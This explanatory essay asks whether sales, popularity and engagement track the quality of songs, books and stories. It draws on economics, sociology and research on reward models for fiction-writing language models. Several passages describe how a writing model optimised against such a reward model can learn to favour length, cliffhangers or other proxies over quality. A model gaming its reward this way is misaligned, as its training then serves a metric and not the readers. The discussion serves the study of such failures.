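# Whether popularity, sales and engagement track creative quality

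## What popularity, sales, engagement and quality measure

An audience outcome is any record of how people respond to a song, book, film or story, such as copies sold, tracks streamed, votes on a post, or whether readers abandon a novel or return for the sequel. Publishers, record companies and online platforms have long used them to decide what to commission and promote, and economists, sociologists and computer scientists have studied how closely audience outcomes track the quality of the work. The question now also matters to developers who train language models to write fiction, because they need some way to identify which of a model's stories are good.

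In mathematics, a program can score a model's work fairly easily by comparing its final answer with the correct one. Stories have no single correct answer. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) point out in *LitBench* that two authors may write different but equally valid stories from the same prompt. Expert readers can judge fiction carefully, but their time is expensive and a training run produces more text than they could read. Data on popularity, sales and engagement are plentiful and cheap, and they come from people who were reading or listening for their own reasons. One Reddit forum, where users write stories in response to each other's prompts, has more than a million stories with votes.

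### From audience record to training signal

Developers who want to use such records usually start with pairs of stories and mark one in each pair as preferred. They may base that choice on a paid judge's opinion or on how audiences responded. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) marked the more widely read story as the better one in about 6,000 of their pairs. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes a simpler use, in which the researchers ranked Reddit stories by score and kept the high-scoring ones as training examples.

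A reward model is a second model trained to predict these marks. It takes a story and returns a number, the reward. In a common version, the probability that readers prefer story A to story B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the stories' rewards and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the marked pairs as closely as possible.

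The reward model then takes the place of the reader in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. In one widely used procedure, the writing model produces several stories for the same prompt and the reward model scores them. The procedure then makes stories that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to storytelling, using a reward model trained partly on professional screenwriters' choices. The writing model receives only the score, not a definition of a good story, so if the reward model gives high scores to something other than quality, training pushes the writing model towards that.

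### What each record requires

Popularity, sales and engagement result from a chain of events, and the quality of the work affects only some of those events. People must come across a book before they can try it, and try it before they can finish, like or recommend it.

| Record | What has to happen first | What else can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Click or view | Someone sees the title, cover or thumbnail | A prominent position, a teasing headline |
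| Sale | Someone sees the work and pays, usually before reading or watching it | Advertising, a low price, a famous name |
| Stream or download | Someone sees the work and tries it | A playlist slot, autoplay |
| Completion, pages read, time spent | Someone tries the work and stays with it | Suspense; brevity for completion, length for time spent |
| Like, upvote or rating | Someone tries at least part of the work and bothers to record a reaction | Early posting, the tastes of the people who vote |
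| Share or recommendation | Someone thinks other people should see the work | Anger, a wish to look clever |
| Return visit or purchase of a sequel | Someone remembers the earlier work and comes back | Habit, an unresolved plot |

Sales reflect what buyers expect more than their experience of reading. A low count is also ambiguous, because a story with four upvotes may have bored a thousand people or delighted four of the five who saw it.

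Engagement is the activity a platform logs while a person is using it, such as clicks, time spent, pages read and replies. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and distinguished engagement from retention, which is a person's choice to return to the platform. They also describe "quality metrics", scores that a platform gives an item regardless of who is looking at it. These typically measure spam, toxicity or unoriginal material, so a dull but harmless poem would pass all of them. They add that a small fraction of users often accounts for most of the engagement on a platform, so a total of likes or replies over-represents its most active users.

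### Four measures of quality

Researchers can't measure a song's quality directly, so to compare it with popularity they need an observable proxy. They have mostly used four proxies.

One measure of quality is popularity among people who cannot influence each other. In the Music Lab experiments, Salganik, Dodds and Watts defined a song's quality as its popularity among participants who could not see what others had downloaded (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*). This measures the taste of a particular population after a short acquaintance with the work, so a piece of music that needs three hearings will do badly.

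The traditional alternative is expert judgment, through reviews, prizes or the decisions of paid judges. Li and colleagues, for example, had screenwriters compare more than 4,000 pairs of stories. Researchers dispute how far experts agree. Fein and colleagues cite the psychologist Teresa Amabile's 1982 research, in which expert writers largely agreed when they ranked poetry and prose, whereas Li and colleagues cite recent studies of creative writing in which human judges agreed poorly. Critics also often know the author's name and sales before they open the book, which may influence their verdicts.

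Researchers can also ask the audience directly. Platforms do this with short surveys about single items ("Is this post worth your time?"), which measure stated preferences, meaning what people say they value rather than what they click on. The surveys usually go to a random sample of users, so the most active users aren't over-represented. But answers are scarce, so platforms use models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlated with real answers at only about 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation. A developer who replaces clicks with these predictions is therefore using a rather poor estimate of a better measure.

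The last measure is survival, meaning whether people still read, perform or reprint a work decades after it appeared. By then the effects of advertising and passing fashion have worn off, but schools and publishers still influence which works stay in circulation. Survival also cannot be used to score a new story.

A book can do well on one of these measures of quality and badly on another. A thriller might win a blind comparison but get poor reviews from critics and leave readers feeling they had wasted their time. A finding that sales follow quality therefore means little unless we know how the researchers measured quality.

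### Three claims in "popularity tracks quality"

The weakest version of the claim that popularity tracks quality is that, across all works, the popular ones are better on average. This is easy to satisfy because there are many works that hardly anyone would finish. Even so, popularity can be a poor guide to the quality of a particular work. In the Music Lab experiment, Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

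Even the modest claim can be hard to test with a platform's own data. Suppose a feed promotes items that score well on either engagement or quality. A low-quality item then appears only if its engagement is high, and a low-engagement item appears only if its quality is high. Engagement and quality will therefore look negatively correlated among the items users see, even if they are unrelated in the whole pool. For this kind of reason, Cunningham and colleagues warn against inferring the underlying correlation from the items in a ranked feed.

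A publisher choosing between two accomplished manuscripts needs a measure that ranks competent works correctly, and so does a developer whose model already writes clean prose. A measure with a respectable overall correlation with quality may not do this. Suppose quality follows a bell curve, popularity equals quality plus an independent bell-shaped error, and the correlation between the two is 0.7. Popularity then puts about three pairs of works in four in the right order. Among the best tenth of works by quality, the correlation falls to about 0.37, and popularity orders only about three pairs in five correctly, compared with half by chance. The audience judges as well as before, but these works are closer together in quality and the error is just as large.

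The strongest claim is that popularity will still indicate quality when people write or compose in order to be popular. Data on existing works cannot settle this alone, because most of their authors had other aims too. The answer depends largely on what kind of error makes popularity differ from quality.

### Noise, bias and Goodhart's law

Some of the error in these measures is noise, which averages out over many works. For example, an editor might add one of two equally good songs to a large playlist only because there was a gap on the Friday it came out, and that song might end the year with ten times the streams. Stream counts would then be misleading about the two songs' relative quality, but nothing in the recordings explains the difference, and over thousands of songs this kind of luck helps all sorts of music.

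Noisier labels increase the amount of data needed to learn which works are better. If luck reverses one label in ten, the better story wins 90% of its comparisons, 40 points more than chance. If luck reverses two in five, it wins 60%, only 10 points more than chance. Because sampling error falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, a researcher needs at least sixteen times as many to detect the smaller margin equally well. The extra data must come from more works, because another million streams of a lucky song will not correct for its luck if the new listeners found it through the same playlist as the earlier ones.

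Bias is error that correlates with some feature of the work. For example, if a serial novel ends every chapter on a cliffhanger, readers may finish it to find out what happens and later regret the time, but the platform still logs a high completion rate. Cliffhangers are detectable in the text, so a reward model trained on completion rates can learn to score them highly, and more data of the same kind will only make the model more confident.

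In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of how people's behaviour can differ from their later judgment. They treat a user as two selves, one impulsive and one reflective, and take the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. Each item has a probability p of appealing to impulse, in which case the user continues without making a decision. Otherwise the reflective self chooses whether to stay. If p is zero, longer sessions mean happier users. If p is above zero, a session can lengthen because the reflective self wants more or because impulse controls more of the decisions, and session length does not show which. In the model, a platform that raises engagement can make users happier or less happy, depending on the content it moves towards.

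Length is a more obvious source of bias. In the Reddit story pairs that Fein and colleagues assembled, the preferred story was the longer one 65% of the time before they rebalanced the data. Longer stories may be better on average, if patient writers produce them, but a reward model could learn to reward length itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem in question answering, where, if informative answers tend to be long, optimising against a reward model that relies on length produces longer answers that are no better.

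This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good one once people adopt it as a target.

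Goodhart's law is too strong when stated without conditions. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out when it holds in a simple case. They write M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the true goal and ξ is an error independent of the goal. They then examine whether M and G still correlate among the works with the highest M. This depends on how often very large errors occur. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the correlation fades extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. When M and G correlate at 0.99 overall, their rough formula implies that the measure remains useful until selection is as strict as one item in tens of billions.

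If the errors instead follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are rare but not negligible. The works at the very top are then there mostly because of a giant error, and M and G can become negatively correlated among them. For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, with the same overall correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% may already be counter-productive. They call Goodhart's law weak where further optimisation is useless and strong where it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, dropped the assumption that error and goal are independent, and found that this does not change the nature of the effect when both have thin tails. Thick tails are at least plausible for sales, since hits outsell the average work many times over,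 but how much of that gap is error is an empirical question.

All of this concerns selection from existing works, but a model can also write new ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes the ordinary loss from an imperfect correlation, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone, from a more abrupt failure in which optimisation leaves the range where the correlation held. A publisher who reads only submitted manuscripts stays more or less within that range. Reinforcement learning can reward texts unlike any that readers have voted on, and the old correlation between votes and quality is no evidence that those texts are good or bad.

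## Economic models of stars and snowballing sales

In music, publishing and film, a few artists take most of the sales, and economists disagree about why. Some think audiences can tell who is best, and cheap copying turns a slight edge in talent into an enormous edge in sales. Others think audiences follow each other's choices, so a star may be no better than many artists who never become popular. A bestseller list is a fairly good ranking of talent under the first explanation, but may mostly reflect luck under the second.

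### Small differences in talent

The American economist Sherwin Rosen set out the talent explanation in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). He started from the observation that quantity is a poor substitute for quality, so two mediocre concerts don't make up for missing one good one. Schulze notes in *Superstars* that Rosen modelled this by giving every performance a fixed cost to the listener on top of its price. Suppose an evening out costs $20 in time and travel and an ordinary singer charges $5, for a total of $25. A singer who gives 10% more pleasure is worth a total of $27.50, so she can charge $7.50, 50% more than her rival.

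A better singer would not become a superstar if she could only sing in one hall at a time. Recordings remove that limit, because another copy costs very little and extra listeners don't spoil the music for the others. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, describes an example by the economists Lex Borghans and Loek Groot in which copies cost nothing and listeners value one artist's record at $2 and her rival's at $1. The rival can cut his price almost to zero, so she can charge only about $1, the difference between the two values. With two listeners she earns $2, the same as she would earn by performing for one of them at the full price. Borghans and Groot conclude that talent and cheap copying are not enough to explain star incomes, but their example has as many artists as listeners. With the same two artists and a million listeners, she would earn $1 million.

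Rosen's model has limits. Adler points out that if several artists tie for the top, competition forces prices down to cost, so even an artist who wins the whole market earns little. If one artist is far better than everyone else, she may earn more by charging a few people a high price. Schulze adds that there are many more stars than the model predicts, because tastes differ and people like variety.

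If Rosen is right, sales rank artists roughly by talent but greatly exaggerate the differences between them. This exaggeration would matter little to a developer who asks only which of two stories sold more, but one who used sales figures as quality scores would badly overrate the hits.

Rosen also assumed that audiences already know who is best. Glenn MacDonald (1988) added a process of discovery, in which newcomers perform, those with bad reviews leave, and audiences pay more to see the survivors because a bad performance is less likely. Terviö (2009), in *Superstars and mediocrities*, argues that discovery can fail because industries may keep too many performers of known but mediocre ability, who crowd out novices with more potential. Proven talent then earns a lot because few people got the chance to prove themselves, even if talent is common.

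### Stars among equals

Adler thinks that stars are often no more talented than many far less successful artists. His explanation, first published in 1985, begins with the idea that the more people know about an artist's work, the more they enjoy it. Economists call this knowledge "consumption capital". A listener builds it by hearing the work, talking about it with friends and reading about it. Popular artists are easier to discuss and read about, so a listener gains by choosing whoever other people have chosen, even if someone else is just as good.

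If a hundred equally talented singers release their first records and listeners pick among them at random, one singer will come out slightly ahead by chance. It is then a little easier to find people to discuss her with, so some listeners switch to her, which makes it easier still. An equally good rival may be unable to win them back even by charging less, because a lower price doesn't give listeners people to discuss the record with. Artists also try to create the early lead themselves. Adler mentions authors who buy their own books to get onto the bestseller list and musicians who pay disc jockeys to play their records.

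This also makes it harder to check whether a star deserves her success. Fans have spent years learning to appreciate their favourite and perhaps a few minutes on an unknown singer. Adler argues that a fair test would compare artists whom listeners know equally well, and that otherwise people will conclude that the less popular artist isn't as good. Listeners' ratings in a survey would therefore tend to match the sales figures even if the star's lead began by chance.

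Adler takes some evidence from the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Brussels. Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours found in 2003 that the random order in which pianists played affected the results, and that pianists who did well went on to greater success. So a lucky advantage can last. But the finding doesn't show that the pianists were equally good, or that audiences wanted to hear whoever other people were hearing. Concert promoters may have taken a high placing as evidence of talent.

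### Information cascades

People who don't care about sharing a culture may still follow each other, because other people's choices are evidence about quality. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, modelled what happens when everyone reasons this way. To apply their model to books, suppose a novel is equally likely to be worth buying or not. Each reader gets a private hint, perhaps from skimming a page in a shop, and the hint is right 60% of the time. Readers decide one after another whether to buy the novel, and each can see earlier readers' choices but not their hints.

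Ann goes first and follows her hint, so Ben can work out her hint from her decision. If his own hint agrees with hers, he does the same as Ann, and if it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose Ann and Ben both bought the book and Cara's hint is bad. Ann must have had a good hint, which cancels Cara's bad one. Ben probably had a good hint too, so the evidence favours buying, and Cara buys the book despite her own hint.

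Cara would also have bought the book if her hint had been good, so Dan, the next reader, learns nothing from her purchase. He is in the same position as Cara was, so he buys it too, and so does everyone after him. Economists call this an informational cascade. If Ann and Ben both decline the book, everyone after them declines it too. If one buys and the other doesn't, their choices cancel out and the process starts again with Cara.

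With hints that are right 60% of the time, a cascade starts after only two readers in 76% of cases, and all later sales then rest on those two readers' first impressions. About 37% of cascades are wrong, which means that readers all pass over a good novel or all buy a bad one. Following the crowd is therefore right about 63% of the time, hardly better than relying on a single hint. If 101 readers instead pooled their hints and went with the majority, they would be right about 98% of the time. Even when hints are right 80% of the time, one cascade in seven is wrong.

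Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that cascades are fragile because they rest on so little information. A modest amount of public news, such as a damning review, can reverse one. The popularity of Adler's stars is harder to reverse because it is part of what audiences enjoy. The basic cascade model also leaves out readers who finish the book and tell others what they thought. If people could see all the earlier hints as well as the purchases, a long enough run of bad opinions would end a mistaken fashion. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) review thirty years of such models and conclude that watching others can pool information efficiently but can also block learning.

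### The Pólya urn

Sales can snowball even if buyers do no reasoning at all. The simplest model of this is the Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya. Someone draws a coloured ball from an urn and puts it back with another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to be drawn next time. Cumulative advantage in a market works the same way, because a lead in sales makes a work more likely to gain further buyers, whatever its merit.

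Suppose two identical songs, A and B, start with one buyer each, and every newcomer picks a song with a probability equal to its current share of buyers. The first newcomer is equally likely to pick either. If she picks A, it leads two to one, and the second newcomer picks it with probability 2/3. The chance that both pick A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both pick B is also 1/3, which leaves a 1/3 chance that they pick different songs.

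The same is true for any number of newcomers. A particular sequence in which *a* newcomers pick A and *b* pick B has probability a! × b! / (a + b + 1)!, where a! means 1 × 2 × ... × a. Every order of the same choices has this probability, because changing the order only rearranges the numbers being multiplied. There are (a + b)! / (a! × b!) possible orders. Multiplying the two expressions gives the probability of the split, 1 / (a + b + 1), which is the same for every split of the same number of newcomers.

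In a large market, song A's final share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. Song A takes at least 80% of the market in a fifth of runs and song B does in another fifth, so one of the two identical songs takes at least 80% in 40% of runs. If buyers ignored each other and chose by coin toss, the split would almost always be close to even.

The earliest buyers have most of the influence. A song that has two buyers when its rival has one will finish ahead in three runs out of four, whether its lead came from quality or luck. Once a thousand people have bought, the next buyer changes the shares by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The shares then look settled, although a rerun could have produced completely different ones. Real buyers also respond to the songs themselves, as participants in the Music Lab experiments did.

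### Tests on record sales

To test Rosen's explanation, economists need a measure of talent that doesn't come from sales. *Superstardom in Popular Music* (Hamlen, 1991) used the harmonic content of singers' voices, which voice specialists treat as a measure of depth and richness. Hamlen compared it with the record sales of 115 singers between 1955 and 1987, allowing for attributes such as sex, race, film appearances and whether the singers wrote their own songs. Singers with richer voices sold more, so listeners did respond to this kind of quality. But a voice that scored 1% higher brought less than 1% more sales, whereas Rosen's explanation requires small differences in talent to become large differences in success.

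This evidence against Rosen is weaker than it looks. Schulze objects that charm, lyrics and stage shows also matter in rock and folk, and mentions Bob Dylan as a star whose voice is not known for its harmony. If voice is a small part of what makes a singer good, we can learn little about talent as a whole from its modest effect on sales. The percentages also depend on the scale used to score voices, and nobody knows whether a voice that scores twice as high is twice as good.

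In a 1994 follow-up, Hamlen found that voice quality mattered less for albums than for singles, and that success with singles helped sell albums. Adler points out that both explanations predict this, because people may buy an album after enjoying the single or after noticing that the singer is popular.

Chung and Cox (1994), in *A Stochastic Model of Superstardom*, asked whether chance and imitation could produce the inequality by themselves, and did not try to measure talent. Their model is a variant of the Pólya urn in which new records keep appearing. Buyers usually pick a record with a probability proportional to its number of previous buyers, but they have a small fixed chance of picking one that nobody has bought. If that chance is close to zero, the model predicts that a fraction 1/(i(i + 1)) of successful artists will have exactly *i* successes. Half should have one, a sixth two,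 and a tenth ten or more.

Chung and Cox compared this formula with the number of gold records, which are awarded for high sales, that 1,377 artists won in the United States between 1958 and 1989. The fit was excellent, and they suggested that the process might explain why success goes to a few lucky artists.

Giles (2005), in *Superstardom in the U.S. Popular Music Industry Revisited*, tested the same formula on American number-one hits and rejected it, decisively for the number of weeks that records stayed at the top and more narrowly for the number of chart-toppers per artist. Spierdijk and Voorneveld (2009) used more powerful tests and found that the formula describes moderate success fairly well but predicts too much snowballing among the biggest stars. *The concentration of commercial success in popular music* reports an excellent fit to gold records with a different formula, in which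 the number of artists with *n* records is inversely proportional to a power of *n*.

Even if Chung and Cox's formula fit the gold-record figures perfectly, that would not show that luck caused the inequality. Schulze notes that a preference for the highest quality, together with some variety in tastes, could also explain the figures. Suppose every successful artist has at least one gold record, and each extra level of talent doubles the number. Suppose also that half of these artists reach level one, a quarter reach level two and an eighth reach level three. Half will then have at least two gold records, a quarter at least four and an eighth at least eight. The formula gives exactly the same proportions, although nobody in this example imitates anybody and luck plays no part.

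The degree of inequality doesn't show whether the best works are on top either. *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues, 2022) models a website where users look at a few items, more often popular ones, and choose the best of those they see. When the bias towards popular items is strong, users need to compare only a few for popularity to match quality in the long run, and the best item can take almost the whole market. When the bias is mild, the market can be more equal, but users may have to compare far more items before the best ones reliably come out on top.

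### Luck and ability across careers

A person's series of works contains more information than a single sales total, because luck should change from one work to the next while ability should stay roughly constant. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues used this idea in 2016 to study about 2,900 physicists, as Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) describe in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*. Sinatra's team modeled a paper's impact as Q × p, where Q is fixed for each scientist and p is luck, which varies from paper to paper. A scientist with twice the Q has twice the impact on average, but any one of her papers may still flop. They also found that a scientist's most successful paper was equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of her papers. Milán Janosov, Federico Battiston and Sinatra reported the same pattern in film, music and books in 2020.

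Q includes anything that stays the same throughout a career, not just talent. A novelist with a famous name and a generous publisher gets help with every book, and that help would raise the novelist's Q. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledged that their mathematics would be the same if Q reflected a scientist's education or institution. In a 2020 preprint, Simkin argued that Q follows promotion more than the quality of the product.

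Momentum, where one success temporarily helps the next, is also a problem. Ibrahim and Zaki tried to separate it from a permanent advantage in about 14,000 careers in open-source software. They measured a project's success by how many other packages came to depend on it. If an advantage is permanent, the success of someone's first project should predict the success of her tenth about as well as that of her second, whereas the correlation should fade as projects get further apart if the advantage comes from momentum. They therefore fitted r(k) = A + Bρᵏ, where r(k) is the correlation between the success of projects *k* places apart, A is the permanent part and Bρᵏ is the part that fades.

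In the researchers' main analysis, the permanent part accounted for about a fifth of the persistence in success. But they had estimated the missing dependency records for January 2020 to August 2022, which made success look smoother than it was. When they removed the affected data, the permanent share rose to 35% in one half of their sample and 100% in the other. They are confident that some contributors reliably do better than others, but consider the split between permanent advantage and momentum unsettled. They decline to call the permanent part ability, because it combines skill with visibility and position on the platform.

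## The sociological case that artistic value is set against sales

Rosen and Adler disagreed about whether buyers find the best artists, but both treated talent as something artists have before anyone buys their work. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu thought that writers, publishers, critics and teachers compete over what counts as good art, and that some of them see high sales as a reason to doubt a work's quality. If he was right, selling well could damage a novel's reputation. Researchers who measured quality by reputation would then be measuring the result of this competition as well as the novel's merits.

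### Writing for the market and for other writers

Bourdieu set out this account in *The Field of Cultural Production* (1983), an essay subtitled "The Economic World Reversed", and developed it in *The Rules of Art* (1996), mostly with French examples. He describes literature as a field, meaning all the people and institutions that make, sell and judge it. The field has two opposite poles, though nobody is entirely at either. At one pole, publishers supply what readers already want, and they need to sell it quickly. At the other, writers write mainly for other writers, who are also their rivals.

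Near the commercial pole, sales and reputation support each other. A publisher who announces a large print run for a book helps make it a bestseller. Reviewers recommend a play by predicting that it will be a hit, and they take a playwright's lack of an audience as proof that he has no talent.

Near the other pole, writers compete for what Bourdieu calls symbolic capital, a reputation among people whose opinion counts in the field. It can eventually bring in money, because a respected author's old books keep selling. But writers can gain it only if they don't seem to be after money. Bourdieu compares this to giving a present, which would become a trade if the giver asked for something in return straight away. If an experimental novel sells 100,000 copies in a month, its author gets her reward straight away, and her peers may suspect that she wrote it to please the public.

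Bourdieu likens this to a game of "loser takes all", but poor sales alone don't earn a writer prestige. They may mean that she refused to compromise or that her book is bad, and Bourdieu notes that writers themselves often can't be sure which. Unpopularity counts in a novel's favor only if other writers admire the book.

A single correlation between sales and artistic standing may be misleading if it combines genres in which the two are related differently. Suppose a researcher collects 100 crime novels, among which the better sellers have better reputations, and 100 experimental novels, among which the better sellers have worse ones. The two patterns might cancel out and leave a correlation near zero, which would describe neither group. With 180 crime novels and 20 experimental ones, the correlation would probably be positive. Bourdieu similarly argues that researchers partly determine their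 results when they choose whom to include, because people in the field disagree about who is really a writer.

The theory is also hard to refute. In *The Market of Symbolic Goods* (1985), Bourdieu treats the gap between public success and recognition by peers as the best indicator of a field's autonomy, or its power to judge work by its own standards. If sales and reputation agree, he can reply that the field had little autonomy. A fair test needs another measure of autonomy. In *The Rules of Art*, he suggests looking at how harshly people in the field treat colleagues who take orders from outsiders such as politicians.

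### Slow sellers and prizewinning bestsellers

Some of Bourdieu's evidence comes from Les Éditions de Minuit, a Paris publisher with about ten employees. One of its novels won a literary prize and sold about 4,300 copies at first, then about 70 a year. Alain Robbe-Grillet's novel *La Jalousie* sold 746 copies in its first year, 1957, but almost 29,500 by 1968, about six times as many as the prizewinner. Samuel Beckett's play *Waiting for Godot*, published in 1952, took five years to reach 10,000 copies and had sold almost 65,000 by 1968. The conflict is therefore between reputation and quick sales, since a respected book may sell very well in the long run, especially once schools start to teach it.

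However, Bourdieu chose these titles knowing how they had turned out. He acknowledges that his graph of their sales has no line for a complete failure, as *Godot* would have been if it had stopped selling in 1952. Of 17 new books that Minuit published over about three years in the early 1970s, 14 had sold fewer than 3,000 copies by the time of a 1975 report. Most slow starts clearly do not lead to lasting success.

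He also compared two groups of living French authors from the early 1970s, 92 from the bestseller lists in the magazine *L'Express* and 106 recommended by *La Quinzaine littéraire*, a review for intellectuals. More than half of the recommended authors published with just three firms, while the bestselling authors mostly used large firms that specialised in quick sales. This supports the idea that there were two fairly separate markets.

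But 63% of the bestselling authors had won literary prizes, compared with 31% of the recommended ones. Measuring quality by prizes would therefore favor the bestselling authors, while using the review's recommendations might favor the others. Bourdieu's explanation is that intellectuals looked down on many of the prize juries. Another possibility is that winning prizes made some of these authors bestsellers.

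### How publishers, critics and prizes confer value

In Bourdieu's view, artists, publishers, critics, dealers and teachers together produce the value of artistic work by lending each other prestige. For example, an established novelist writes a preface for a newcomer, who later calls the novelist a master. A critic champions an unknown painter and gains a reputation for good judgment if others come to agree. In French painting, the Academy acted as the final judge until the middle of the nineteenth century. Since then, no institution has had enough authority to settle disputes about artistic value.

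James English, an American literary scholar who later wrote *The Economy of Prestige* (2005), studied how prizes do this. His essay *Winning the Culture Game* (2002) focuses on Britain's Booker Prize for fiction, which began in 1968. The prize almost collapsed within a few years because publishers threatened to stop nominating books and many people refused to be judges. Then John Berger, who won in 1972, used his acceptance speech to denounce the sponsor's record in Guyana and promised half his prize money to the Black Panthers. Newspapers published about 50 stories on the prize in 1971 and about 200 in 1972. Prestigious judges became easier to find, and the BBC later began to televise the ceremony.

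Within about a decade of its near-collapse, the Booker was generating more publicity, renown and sales for its winner than all other British literary prizes combined. English argues that scandal was essential to this success. Critics who called the prize a farce kept it in the news, and its chief administrator, Martin Goff, deliberately took advantage of their attacks. English thinks artists no longer see prizes and prestige as the simple opposites they were for Gustave Flaubert, who said in the nineteenth century that "honors dishonor".

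A prize like the Booker can raise both a novel's sales and its artistic standing, even if the judges chose almost at random from a list of good novels. Prizewinning books may sell well because readers recognise their quality, or because readers saw them on television.

On a modest reading of Bourdieu, institutions decide which of many good books become famous. On a more radical reading, "good" means only the current result of the competition, so it makes little sense to ask whether sales track quality. The arguments above don't prove the radical reading. One way to choose between the two is to test how well people agree about a text when they don't know its reputation.

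### Testing whether prestige is in the text

In 2013, the Dutch project The Riddle of Literary Quality surveyed almost 14,000 readers about 401 recent novels. Participants rated novels from 1 to 7 on how literary they were, without a definition, and separately on how good they were. The literary ratings therefore measure something closer to prestige than enjoyment.

*A Data-Oriented Model of Literary Language* (2017), by Andreas van Cranenburgh and Rens Bod, describes a model that predicts these literary ratings from the novels' texts. The model used features such as pairs of neighbouring words and recurring pieces of sentence structure, taken from 1,000 sentences of each novel. On novels outside its training data, it explained 61% of the variation in average ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.78 between predicted and actual ratings.

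A model can predict novels' prestige from their text even if most of that prestige doesn't come from the text. Suppose readers judged entirely by the cover and rated every thriller 4 and every literary novel 6. A model could learn to recognise thrillers from words like "detective" and "corpse" and so explain 100% of the variation, even though nobody had judged the writing. We also can't attribute the unexplained 39% to reputation, because it includes chance and anything about the plot or style that the model missed.

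Dutch readers did judge partly by labels. Some justified a low rating with comments such as "It's a suspense novel", and literary novels by women scored half a point lower on average than those by men. *The Riddle of Literary Quality*, Karina van Dalen-Oskam's book about the project, describes unconscious biases among the readers. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn these prejudices along with readers' taste. However, word frequencies also predicted ratings among the more highly rated novels, so the project's model was probably doing more than separating thrillers from literary fiction.

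In *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test*, Van Cranenburgh and Koolen (2020) showed 48 people 250-word extracts from eight Dutch novels, without titles or authors' names and with the main characters' names reduced to initials. Four of the novels had scored at least 5.5 for literariness in the survey, and the other four had scored between 3.5 and 5.

Most participants' rankings of the extracts correlated above 0.4 with the survey's ranking. Of the eight novels, the survey's highest-rated came top again and its lowest-rated came bottom, but the order of the other six changed a lot. Two thrillers ranked 147th and 156th in the survey came fourth and third, ahead of a literary novel ranked seventh. Among those six, the correlation between the two rankings was slightly negative, although six novels are too few for this to mean much.

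The test suggests that readers can recognise very literary prose without knowing who wrote it, and that genre and the author's sex may affect finer judgments. But participants also read only extracts instead of whole books. One thriller did better as an extract than as a whole book, perhaps because of its plot, which one reviewer had called predictable. Van Cranenburgh and Koolen, who recruited participants from their own social network, present the study as a pilot. They propose showing the same extracts to two groups, one with authors' names and one without, to isolate the effect of the name.

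Even an anonymous extract contains social clues. Several participants called one extract less literary because it mentioned football. Participants also disagreed about a passage in which a woman thinks "I am Mrs Pacman". One quoted it to justify a score of 6 and another a score of 1. Readers who don't know the author's name can still judge a text by what they have learned about which subjects and styles belong in literature. People could therefore agree about a text either because it is good or because they have learned the same conventions.

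### Works that are both popular and respected

Bourdieu's claim concerns quick success among artists who value their independence from the public. He never claimed that money and prestige exclude each other, and in *The Market of Symbolic Goods* he says that commercial success may reinforce a work's cultural standing. Works that are both popular and respected are therefore weak counterexamples. One is Thomas Keneally's *Schindler's Ark*, which won the Booker in 1982; his editor compared the effect of the win to an avalanche. A better counterexample would be a novel that sold enormously at once and that experimental writers immediately admired.

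The British media scholar David Hesmondhalgh (2006) makes the more damaging criticism, in *Bourdieu, the media and cultural production*, that Bourdieu analysed large-scale commercial production only occasionally and in fragments, despite its importance in modern culture. Hesmondhalgh recommends combining Bourdieu's theory with British and American research on how media companies work. Austin, in *Bourdieu on Media and Film*, also notes that Bourdieu wrote much more about literature, theatre and painting than about film and the media. Negus (2002) complains that Bourdieu gave little detail about the people who work in advertising, marketing and entertainment.

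This is a serious gap, because most hit songs, films and bestsellers come from the commercial part of the field. Even if experimental poets distrust bestsellers, that doesn't help a publisher decide which of two thrillers is better. Bourdieu distinguishes "bourgeois" art, which has a wealthy audience and official honours, from purely popular entertainment. But this distinction mainly ranks works by the social class of their audiences, so it is little help in comparing works that compete for the same audience.

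Critics have also come to take some popular forms seriously. Bob Dylan won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016, and the rapper Kendrick Lamar won the Pulitzer Prize for Music in 2018. Popular genres have their own honours too. Charles den Tex, who wrote one of the thrillers in the Dutch experiment, has won the leading Dutch award for suspense fiction three times. A crime writer can therefore seek both high sales and the respect of specialists in the genre.

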